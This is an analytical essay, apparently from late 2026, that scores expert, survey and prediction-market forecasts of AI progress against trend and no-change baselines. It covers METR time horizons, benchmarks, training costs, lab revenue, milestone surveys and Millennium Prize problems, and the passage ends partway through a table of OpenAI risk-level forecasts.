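Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* bet on the same question. In March, they put an 18% chance on a doubling time below 3 months, 18% on 3 to 3.5 months and 17% on 3.5 to 4 months, which implies a median of about 3.9 months. They put only a 5% chance on a doubling time longer than the 7 months METR originally published.

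Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. By that figure, the traders' median is too slow by 0.3 months and the revised trend of 131 days (4.3 months) by 0.7 months. The traders were closer than the trend, but by less than the spread between the methods of estimating it. They had an advantage over the survey's respondents because by March they could see both METR's revision and the result for Opus 4.6.

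The question resolves to the best-fitting doubling time for record-setting models on 31 December, using the method in the survey's notes. The rules allow a new set of tasks if METR presents a clear successor with questions of comparable difficulty at each length. The ruling could depend on whether the much longer tasks in the November update meet that condition.

### LEAP's forecasts of the 80% horizon

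In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, almost the same as METR's original seven-month doubling trend gives. The public expected 3 hours. The 131-day doubling time, which METR had published almost three months before the survey opened, gives about 5.8 hours. So the experts either hadn't taken in the faster trend or didn't expect it to last.

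The survey closed on 11 May, so panelists who answered in its last three days could have seen METR's result for the Claude Mythos preview. A fair test would give them a separate baseline. A baseline that starts at 3.1 hours on 8 May reaches 6.7 hours by the end of the year if it doubles every seven months, and 10.9 hours if it doubles every 131 days.

Later evidence suggests that the experts' median will prove too low. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 and 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizons are roughly 9 and 6 hours. These extrapolated horizons are estimates, since nobody measured them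 on METR's tasks. If they are right, the experts' 3.4 hours is too low by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6, and the 131-day trend is much closer.

Naam made the comparison to argue that the benchmark greatly exaggerates what AI can do in ordinary research work, where tasks are messier. LEAP asked about METR's benchmark, so this doesn't affect the scoring, but it makes an accurate forecast less useful for judging how much of a researcher's job AI can take over.

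The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours also seems inconsistent with their median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply a doubling time of about three years after 2026, compared with seven months before. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling time of up to 20 months. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, and medians from separate questions need not form a consistent path. Neither trend includes such a slowdown. From 1.5 hours in April 2026, the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027, and the 131-day trend in March 2027.

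### One more problem solved, or five

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a coding benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems that its organisers replace regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

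A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set contained only 15 problems, and that the best four models had each solved one of them when the survey opened. The starting value was therefore about 7%, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to one more solved problem. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four earlier models had together already solved three different problems, so the reader thought the gain overstated the improvement in AI's abilities.

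The rules also favour high scores because the question counts the best score on any set. The result can't fall below 33%, even if every model does worse on a harder next set. Forecasters should have allowed for the chance of a lucky high score on one of several sets.

The experts still beat a no-change forecast. If the final result is exactly 33%, their skill is 0.28 in points and 0.42 in log-odds. If it is higher, their skill in points falls, because both forecasts then miss by a wide margin. One solved problem is too little data to calculate a trend line. The panel's forecasts also varied a lot around the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

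### FrontierMath again

Cotra derived her FrontierMath forecast for 2026 from her ECI forecast. An ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the benchmark's first three tiers, which AI Digest had asked about a year earlier. She lowered this to 80% because progress tends to slow as scores approach the ceiling. By June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that the best score would reach at least 80% that year.

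Extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores gives a lower figure than Cotra's forecast. A log-odds line from 24% at the end of 2024 through 40.7% a year later reaches 60% at the end of 2026. Starting instead from Epoch AI's 18.7% for o3, so that both scores come from the same evaluator, raises this to 67%. If the final score is 80% or more, Cotra will have beaten both lines because she relied on an index of many benchmarks instead of two scores on one.

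The flawed problems that Epoch AI later found could reverse that win. If scores are rescaled so that the true ceiling of 57% counts as 100%, the starting value of 40.7% becomes 71%, and the 24% from a year earlier becomes 42%. The log-odds line then gives a forecast of 90% for the end of 2026. If the final score is also corrected, Cotra's 80% will be closer than that forecast only if the score is below about 85%.

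## Scoring forecasts of compute, spending and revenue

Computing power, training costs and revenue are the quantities in AI most likely to grow by a steady factor each year, so the log-linear baseline should be hard to beat on them.

### The most expensive training run

XPT participants forecast how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to a comparison Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Another commonly quoted figure for the experts is $65 million.

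Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million. Estimates for GPT-4, released that March, are similar but uncertain. The record can't fall, so the 2024 record must be at least as high. If spending kept growing by 34% to 91% a year, the range Epoch AI used in its model, the 2024 record was between $80 million and $115 million.

The trend visible in 2022 was much lower. One XPT team wrote that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, and that Google's language model PaLM cost about as much as the older game-playing system AlphaZero. Another team estimated that GPT-3, released in 2020, cost $4.6 million to train. Extending a log-linear trend from GPT-3's cost to $10 million two years later gives about $23 million at the end of 2024.

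| Forecast for 2024 | Cost | Too low by a factor of, if the record was $60 million | If it was $115 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | 6 | 11.5 |
| Trend since GPT-3 | $23 million | 2.6 | 5 |
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Experts | $60 million | Exact | 1.9 |

Both groups beat both baselines, whatever the exact cost. They were also right to ignore a much steeper trend from 2018, which one team calculated implied a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024. That figure was more than 1,700 times too high.

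OpenAI had probably already spent the money on GPT-4 when the tournament closed in October 2022, since one participant knew the model's MMLU score. So the superforecasters' median spending forecast for 2024 may have been too low even for 2022. One team expected GPT-4 to be about the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla because developers seemed to be running out of text to train on. The baselines lacked the same private information, so comparing the forecasts with them is still fair.

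Comparing the two groups in early 2023 would have been less fair, because early results tend to favour whoever gave the higher number. A forecast of a record that is too low is proven wrong as soon as someone passes it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline.

### Growth rates to 2030 and 2050

Hadshar also calculated the yearly growth implied by the XPT forecasts for later years and compared it with the growth rates in Epoch AI's model. The table shows all of these rates, converted to factors per year.

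| Growth per year | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.06 to 1.11 | 1.06 to 1.20 | 1.34 to 1.91 |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

The XPT ranges for spending are far below Epoch AI's, but they cover 2024 to 2050, and growth at Epoch AI's highest rate couldn't last that long. Starting from $60 million, 26 years of growth by a factor of 1.91 a year would lead to a training run costing over $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. A forecaster who expected a few more years of fast growth and then a plateau could reasonably give a low average. Even so, the experts' highest rate is well below Epoch AI's lowest rate, which would lead to a cost of about $120 billion in 2050, a figure that is not absurd.

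These differences greatly affect the results of models that use them as inputs. Epoch AI's model estimates when AI will be able to raise world output by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with the model's default inputs, 2052 with the XPT experts' growth rates and spending estimate, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the gap than any other input.

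The algorithm question was how much less computing power developers would need to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012. By May 2019 they needed 44 times less, an improvement by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The superforecasters' whole range is below that rate, and the experts' range only just reaches it. So both groups expected progress to slow on the measure they were forecasting. Epoch AI's figures are broader because they also cover language models.

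One team extended the trend to a 382-fold improvement by the end of 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Others replied that such fast improvement is hard to sustain and usually returns to a normal rate. A third argument was that the official figure could stay at 44 however good the algorithms became, because nobody had submitted results to the public leaderboard OpenAI had created for them. A no-change forecast would then win even if the algorithms had improved.

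### Training compute and the fastest supercomputer

In a tournament on long-run statistics, Metaculus asked its public forecasters and a group drawn from its most accurate 2% to predict the number of operations used to train the largest AI model and the speed of the fastest supercomputer in the official ranking. The results were published in February 2023. The baselines in the table use the latest values at the end of 2022 and the growth since mid-2020.

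| Forecast for 2025 | Largest training run (10²⁴ operations) | Fastest supercomputer (10¹⁸ operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Trend since mid-2020 | About 30 | 3.5 |
| Top forecasters | 29 | 4.1 |
| Public forecasters | 66 | 4.5 |
| Actual | About 500 | 1.8 |

On training compute, the top forecasters matched the recent trend almost exactly, and both were too low by a factor of 17. The public forecasters were too low by a factor of 8, and a forecast of no change was too low by a factor of 200. The longer trend since 2010, a doubling every six months, gives 160, which is too low by a factor of 3. For METR's time horizon, the trend with the longest history did worst, so neither a short nor a long window is reliably better.

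The actual figure is an estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and it would have to be several times too high to change the order of the forecasts.

The same forecasters expected too much growth in supercomputers. A no-change forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6, while the trend was too high by a factor of 2 and the two groups' forecasts were too high by factors of 2.3 and 2.5. Computing power grew enormously in those years, but much of the growth was in data centres that AI companies mostly don't enter in the ranking. The forecasters may have judged the technology correctly but misjudged what the ranking would include.

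### Half of the 2025 revenue error

The AI Digest survey's median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of that error came from the $4.7 billion starting figure given to respondents, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic.

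| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Revenue | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the survey's figure | $4.7 billion | 6.5 |
| No change from the corrected figure | $6.4 billion | 4.8 |
| Tripling from the survey's figure | $14.1 billion | 2.2 |
| Survey median | $16 billion | 1.9 |
| Tripling from the corrected figure | $19.2 billion | 1.6 |
| Result | $30.4 billion | |

Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating two- to threefold annual growth. The median forecast was more accurate than tripling the figure they saw, but less accurate than tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion. Applying their median growth factor of 3.4 to the corrected figure would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting figure explains about half of the median's error, and faster growth than expected explains the rest.

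A later group of nine forecasters did only slightly better when they answered the same question in February 2025 in Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). Their median was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of their distribution ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The result was above that range.

The faster growth came mainly from Anthropic. Its annualized revenue reached about $10.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That is 12 times the figure a year earlier. The other two companies had the remaining $19.6 billion or so, 3.6 times OpenAI's starting figure. Respondents who expected revenue to triple were therefore nearly right about OpenAI, which had 86% of the revenue when they answered.

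Extending the past growth rate of a total can give a forecast that is too low when one part grows much faster than the rest. That part's share increases, so the total's growth speeds up even if each part keeps growing at a constant rate. Extending a separate trend line for each company avoids this problem, but a small company's growth rate is more likely to change.

### What annualized revenue measures

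Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its current rate. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) explains that companies may scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or a single day. Anthropic usually multiplies its latest month's revenue by 12. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year.

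For a fast-growing company, annualized revenue at the end of a year is much higher than the year's actual revenue. If annualized revenue grew smoothly from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion over a year, the year's revenue would be only about $15 billion. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question as asking for the year's total, which was close to her forecast of $17 billion. She still counts the forecast as a miss, because the figure she had multiplied was annualized. Few respondents seem to have made this mistake. Of the 33 who explained their answers, Epoch AI found nine who clearly meant annualized revenue and two who clearly meant the full year.

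The companies also count sales through partners differently (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

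The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods of calculating revenue is large enough to affect a forecast's score. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, a figure adjusted to match Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, it was $50 billion. A forecasting question about "publicly reported" revenue could resolve to either figure unless its rules specify the method.

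### Cotra's $110 billion for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the three companies' combined revenue in December, multiplied by 12, would be $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She describes the $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. The $110 billion is the forecast to score because she gave it as her median.

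A no-change forecast for 2026 is $30.5 billion. Repeating 2025's growth rate gives about $145 billion if that rate is calculated from the corrected 2024 figure, or $198 billion if it is calculated from the outdated one. An error in the 2024 figure can therefore distort the 2026 baseline as well.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to its securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). 赵 gives estimates of $69 billion to $74 billion for Anthropic at the end of September. xAI probably adds little, since Epoch AI puts the revenue of every smaller dedicated developer below $1 billion in late 2025. The latest figures add up to about $120 billion to $125 billion.

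On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's forecast will be closer than the trend if the final total is below $126 billion. If OpenAI is still at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to end the year below about $76 billion for that to happen. The estimates for September imply that Anthropic's revenue was growing by 3.4% to 6.6% a month, which would bring it to between $76 billion and $90 billion by the end of December. The trend is therefore more likely to be closer, but not by much. If OpenAI's partner sales were counted in full, the total would already be about $140 billion, and the trend would be closer.

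Cotra's skill against no change will be about 0.8 to 0.9 in any of these cases.

Growth over the year was much less steady than the close finish suggests. By the end of July the combined figure was about $100 billion, compared with $76 billion on the trend line and $64 billion on a steady path to Cotra's forecast. Both looked far too low, but growth then slowed sharply. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, calculates that Anthropic barely grew between July and September.

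Its quarterly revenue shows how badly a short trend can fail at such a moment. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion. The same growth rate in the next quarter would have brought it to $28.3 billion, which was too high by a factor of 1.7. A forecast of no change was too low by a factor of 1.5. A forecast based on average growth over the previous three quarters was $23.5 billion, too high by a factor of 1.4 and slightly better than the forecast of no change.

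The companies' own early forecasts for 2026 were lower than Cotra's. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times and Anthropic for 4 times or less. If those factors applied to annualized revenue, the total would be about $86 billion. Epoch AI found that exponential curves fit both companies' past revenue almost perfectly, but warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger. So far, the companies' cautious forecasts have been less accurate than both Cotra's forecast and the trend.

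### Do people shade growth downward?

Forecasts of AI spending and revenue have mostly been too low. One explanation is that people expect less growth than the past trend implies, perhaps because they add a fixed amount each year when they should multiply by a fixed factor. The next table compares forecast growth with the recent trend, as a test of this explanation.

| Forecast | Growth forecast | Recent trend | Actual growth |
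|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost, 2022 to 2024 (superforecasters) | 3.5-fold | 2.3-fold | At least 6-fold |
| Training compute, 2022 to 2025 (top Metaculus forecasters) | 12-fold | 12-fold | 200-fold |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2022 to 2025 (top Metaculus forecasters) | 3.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Revenue in 2025 (survey median) | 3.4-fold | 2- to 4-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Revenue in 2026 (Cotra) | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | About 4-fold so far |

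Only Cotra's forecast is clearly below the trend. The range for 2025 revenue combines the two- to threefold growth that respondents cited with the three- to fourfold growth that Cotra had heard of elsewhere. The other forecasts roughly matched or exceeded the trend, and growth then sped up or slowed down. Over one to three years, these forecasters mostly failed to foresee changes in the growth rate, as a trend line also would have.

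The forecasters' written reasons also suggest that they can calculate exponential growth. Survey respondents reasoned in growth factors, and the XPT team that extended the algorithm trend did the exponential arithmetic correctly.

The evidence for shading is much better over longer periods. The XPT forecasts for algorithms and for spending up to 2050 assumed slower growth than in the past. Participants explained that they expected technology companies to cut costs as borrowing became more expensive, training data to run short, and cheaper chips to offset the demand for bigger models. Some thought researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon stop paying for it. A smaller group argued that rich companies were competing hard and had strong incentives to spend. Four years later, according to Nolan, Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing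 and infrastructure. That supports the smaller group so far, though it doesn't show what will happen by 2050.

Some shading is sensible even without such arguments, because a growth rate measured over a few years is partly luck. In Farmer and Lafond's notation, where μ is the true yearly growth in logarithms, K the typical shock and m the number of past changes, the best fraction of the measured growth to carry forward is

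μ² / (μ² + K²/m)

This fraction minimises the expected squared error. For revenue growing 4.8-fold a year, μ is about 1.56. With two past changes and a K of 0.5, the fraction is 0.95, and the baseline for 2026 falls from $145 billion to about $134 billion. Cotra's forecast kept only 82% of the logarithmic growth. Allowing for luck alone would justify a reduction that large only if revenue growth typically varied by a factor of nearly 3 from year to year, so she must also have expected a real slowdown.

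Expectations can also rise too high after a burst of growth. Forlini reports that OpenAI's $50 billion in November was about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a target of over $60 billion. The growth it budgeted at the start of the year would have led to only about $43 billion. Investors had come to expect more than $100 billion from Anthropic by December, but at its September pace it would reach about $89 billion.

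## Scoring dated milestones in surveys and prediction markets

Revenue has a value every month that a scorer can compare with a forecast, but a milestone such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant has none until somebody builds the machine. Milestones also usually have no earlier series to extrapolate, so the scorer has to use a baseline of no change, a base rate, or an earlier survey median or market price carried forward.

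### Milestones nobody has reached yet

Suppose Ana predicts that four milestones will arrive in 2026, and they arrive in 2020, 2024, 2028 and 2032. Her dates are right on average. But a scorer who checks at the end of 2026 and counts only the milestones reached will see the two that came six years and two years early, and conclude that her dates are four years too late on average. Statisticians call the other two milestones censored, because the scorer knows only that they will arrive after 2026, if at all.

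To include censored milestones, the scorer needs F(t), the probability the forecaster gave to reaching the milestone by date t, and f(t), the slope of that curve. On the day of the check, c, the logarithmic score is

−ln f(t) for a milestone reached at date t

−ln(1 − F(c)) for a milestone not reached yet

If Ana gave a 50% chance to a milestone that AI has still not reached, her penalty is 0.69. A forecaster who expected slower progress and gave it 20% gets a penalty of only 0.22. A simpler method treats every milestone as a yes-or-no question on the day of the check but, unlike scoring the whole curve, it counts a near miss as a plain failure. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event that happens a week after the deadline, which counts against anyone who called it likely.

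### The 2016 survey after ten years

The first AI Impacts survey is now old enough to check. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Each person gave three year-probability pairs. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The medians of the averaged curves fall before 2027 for 21 of the 32 milestones. The table shows eight of these, each with the public result that came closest.

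| Milestone | Median date | Closest result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | None by that date | Too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | January 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals, July 2019 | Half a year late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | January 2022 | None by that date | Too early |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league, October 2019 | Disputed |
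| Write simple algorithms in Python | August 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, August 2021 | 3 years late |
| Assemble any LEGO set | October 2024 | None by that date | Too early |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | March 2025 | Agent57, March 2020 | 5 years late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | January 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 years late |

The researchers predicted dates that were too late for writing and programming and too early for robots. If the scorer left out the three milestones that AI didn't reach on time, only the forecasts that were too late would remain, and the researchers would look uniformly too cautious.

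Several of these rulings are open to argument. AlphaStar ranked above nearly all human players but never showed that it could win half its games against the very best. The survey also asked when each milestone would be feasible, not when somebody would achieve it. The 2023 edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), defines "feasible" as something one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement in less than a year if it chose to. A milestone demonstrated in March 2020 was therefore probably feasible in 2019, which would make the late forecasts even later than the table suggests. The definition also makes it hard to prove that a milestone was not feasible, because perhaps a rich laboratory could have built a superhuman Angry Birds player by 2019 but none tried.

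AI Impacts graded all 32 milestones in early 2023. The researchers' forecasts implied that AI would have reached about nine by then, and the grader counted ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Answering "not yet" for every milestone would have scored 0.31, because ten of the 32 answers would have been wrong, so the researchers' skill against no change was about 0.33. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so they had the overall pace about right up to 2023. But a flat 31% for every milestone would also have scored about 0.21. Although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right number, the comparison suggests that the researchers judged the overall pace better than they judged which milestones would come first.

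Checking only the milestones with medians before 2027 creates its own bias, because it leaves out milestones that the researchers expected much later but that have already happened. They expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2050. That looks decades too late now that AI has settled a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

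### The wording moves the date

Half of the respondents in these surveys named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within a fixed number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second produces later dates. In 2023, the median wait for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 17 years under the first question and 34 under the second. The survey's combined figure was 24 years.

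If the effect was equally large for the 2016 milestones, it could explain some of the errors in the table. Dividing the forecast 9.6-year wait for a good school essay by 1.4 gives 6.8 years, almost exactly the time until GPT-4 came out. The same correction cuts the forecast Atari wait from 8.8 years to 6.2, still well over the actual 3.8. The way the survey asked the question may therefore explain all of the error in the essay forecast, but only part of the error in the Atari forecast.

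How a milestone is defined matters even more than how the question is framed. The surveys asked some people when machines could do all tasks and others when machines could do all occupations.

| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet the 2023 dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible. Whatever the reason, a scorer can't treat either date as simply what researchers believe.

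None of these 50% dates has arrived, so the only possible test so far is whether the forecasts moved in a consistent direction. Forecasters who use everything they know should revise their dates earlier about as often as later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 of the 32 narrower milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Since more than a year had also passed, the average remaining wait shrank by over two years. The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the respondents evidently had not expected them.

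In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues recontacted the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 sets of answers. This group's median date for machines that outdo humans at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change isn't statistically significant with so few people, but it went in the opposite direction from the large revision of 2023. If such machines arrive before 2069, repeating the 2016 date will have been more accurate than the group's update.

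The researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave 2060, practically the same as in 2016, for a slightly easier goal (more than 90% of economically relevant tasks). Forecasts for some narrower milestones changed more. The 2019 group expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. Zhang and colleagues give 2059 as the 2016 forecast for that milestone, but the original report on the 2016 survey gives 2049. The two figures probably differ because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual answers by a different method. The forecast therefore moved earlier by 25 or 15 years, depending on which 2016 figure one uses.

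### Metaculus and its base rate

Public platforms let forecasters update until a question closes, so they should do better than a survey that people answer once. In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its record on 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical questions about AI. It scored the plain crowd median and the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. Lower scores are better.

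| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Metaculus' baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The crowd's skill against these baselines is 0.17 on yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on numerical ones. Metaculus published the review to answer a critic who had called its AI forecasts close to chance, based on a smaller sample with a Brier score of 0.237. It also ran a simulation in which the crowd's probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The simulated crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because some questions are inherently uncertain.

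But the baselines are very weak. On yes-or-no questions, the baseline is to answer 50% every time, yet about 70% of questions on Metaculus' main feed resolve "no", according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. If the AI questions resolved at the same rate, a rule that always answered 30% would have scored 0.21. Compared with that rule, the crowd median would have almost no advantage, and the Metaculus prediction would have a skill of about 0.13. Metaculus also averaged each forecast over the whole life of the question, so the scores include late updates, made when the answer was often becoming obvious.

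The numerical baseline spreads probability evenly over the range the question's author allowed, so it is easy to beat when a cautious author sets a wide range. Neither comparison shows whether the crowd beat a trend line.

Metaculus forecasts did worse on AI than on other subjects. Prieto scored the 69 of 111 questions in the Open Philanthropy tournament that had resolved by June 2023, using a logarithmic score where spreading probability evenly earns zero and higher is better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, even though the tournament paid prizes. A Metaculus employee objected that many AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site and makes them harder. That's a fair objection to the size of the gap, although Prieto found no sign that forecasts did worse on longer-range AI questions than on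 shorter ones.

He found no overall bias in the forecasts across all 69 questions because errors on different subjects offset each other. The crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubts this means AI was improving faster than its wider influence was growing, partly because the computing questions were about the official ranking of supercomputers, many of which do little AI work.

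### Copying an old price forward

Questions about the Millennium Prize problems allow a small test of whether crowds improve on their own earlier forecasts. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. As the number of forecasters rose from 14 to 17, the median moved from December 2033 to December 2035, and the probability of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%.

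On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents worked for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a journal publishes a proof by an independent AI before 2030, the crowd's old forecast will have been better than its new one.

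The price on the later copy of Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* moved slightly in the right direction, from 24% to 27%, which improves the Brier score for a "yes" from 0.58 to 0.53. The market's rules exclude computer-assisted proofs like that of the four-colour theorem. OpenAI's agents have a strong claim under that rule. The case for the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers, is weaker. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had found that proof working together with Claude.

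A third crowd, on the Metaculus question *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), gave a 38% chance that the next solution to a Millennium Prize Problem would come from AI. Only one of the problems had been solved before, by a human, so Laplace's rule of succession gives 33%. The two forecasts are about equally good, and both are far better than a flat "no".

### A correct "no" about a solved problem

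In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The table compares the experts' median forecasts, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), with forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, and with a base rate. One problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes were announced, so the base rate assumes a 1-in-25 chance per year that a human or AI solves another.

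| Forecast | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Base rate, any solver | 9% | 19% | 46% |

The experts' first two forecasts nearly match the base rate. In effect, they treated AI as no more likely to solve a problem in the next five years than mathematicians had been in the past. AI then settled two of the problems in under three months.

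Even so, the correct answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he put 2027 close to zero because he had found this rule. With a "no", his Brier score on that question will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert and 0.0001 for a baseline that gives 1% to everything. If the question had been whether AI would produce a correct proof by the end of 2027, the experts would score best and the 1% baseline worst, because the experts gave the highest probability.

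The 2030 question is still open. The only earlier prize took more than seven years from publication to award. Computer checking should shorten the debate over whether the new proofs are correct, and independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof with several checkers within a day. But the rules require publication in a recognised outlet and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, so the two-year wait may not have started.

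The panel's written reasons help explain the low numbers. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and many people with high forecasts cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution was near. People with low forecasts argued that current AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts that such problems need. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests they were partly right about the AI but wrong that the problem needed new concepts. Both teams working on it relied heavily on a method that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had been developing for years, and extending that method was enough.

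Machine-learning researchers had been even more pessimistic in the 2023 survey. Their median forecast was that AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem of this kind without further human help. A baseline that ignores AI and assumes one Millennium solution every 23 years, the rate up to that point, gives a median date around the end of 2039 for the next solution by anybody, which was still about ten years closer.

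### Ratings that a company sets for itself

In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas. A forecast of no change was a natural baseline, since each question was about a rise.

| Area | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
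| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Cancelled | 0.16 if "no" |

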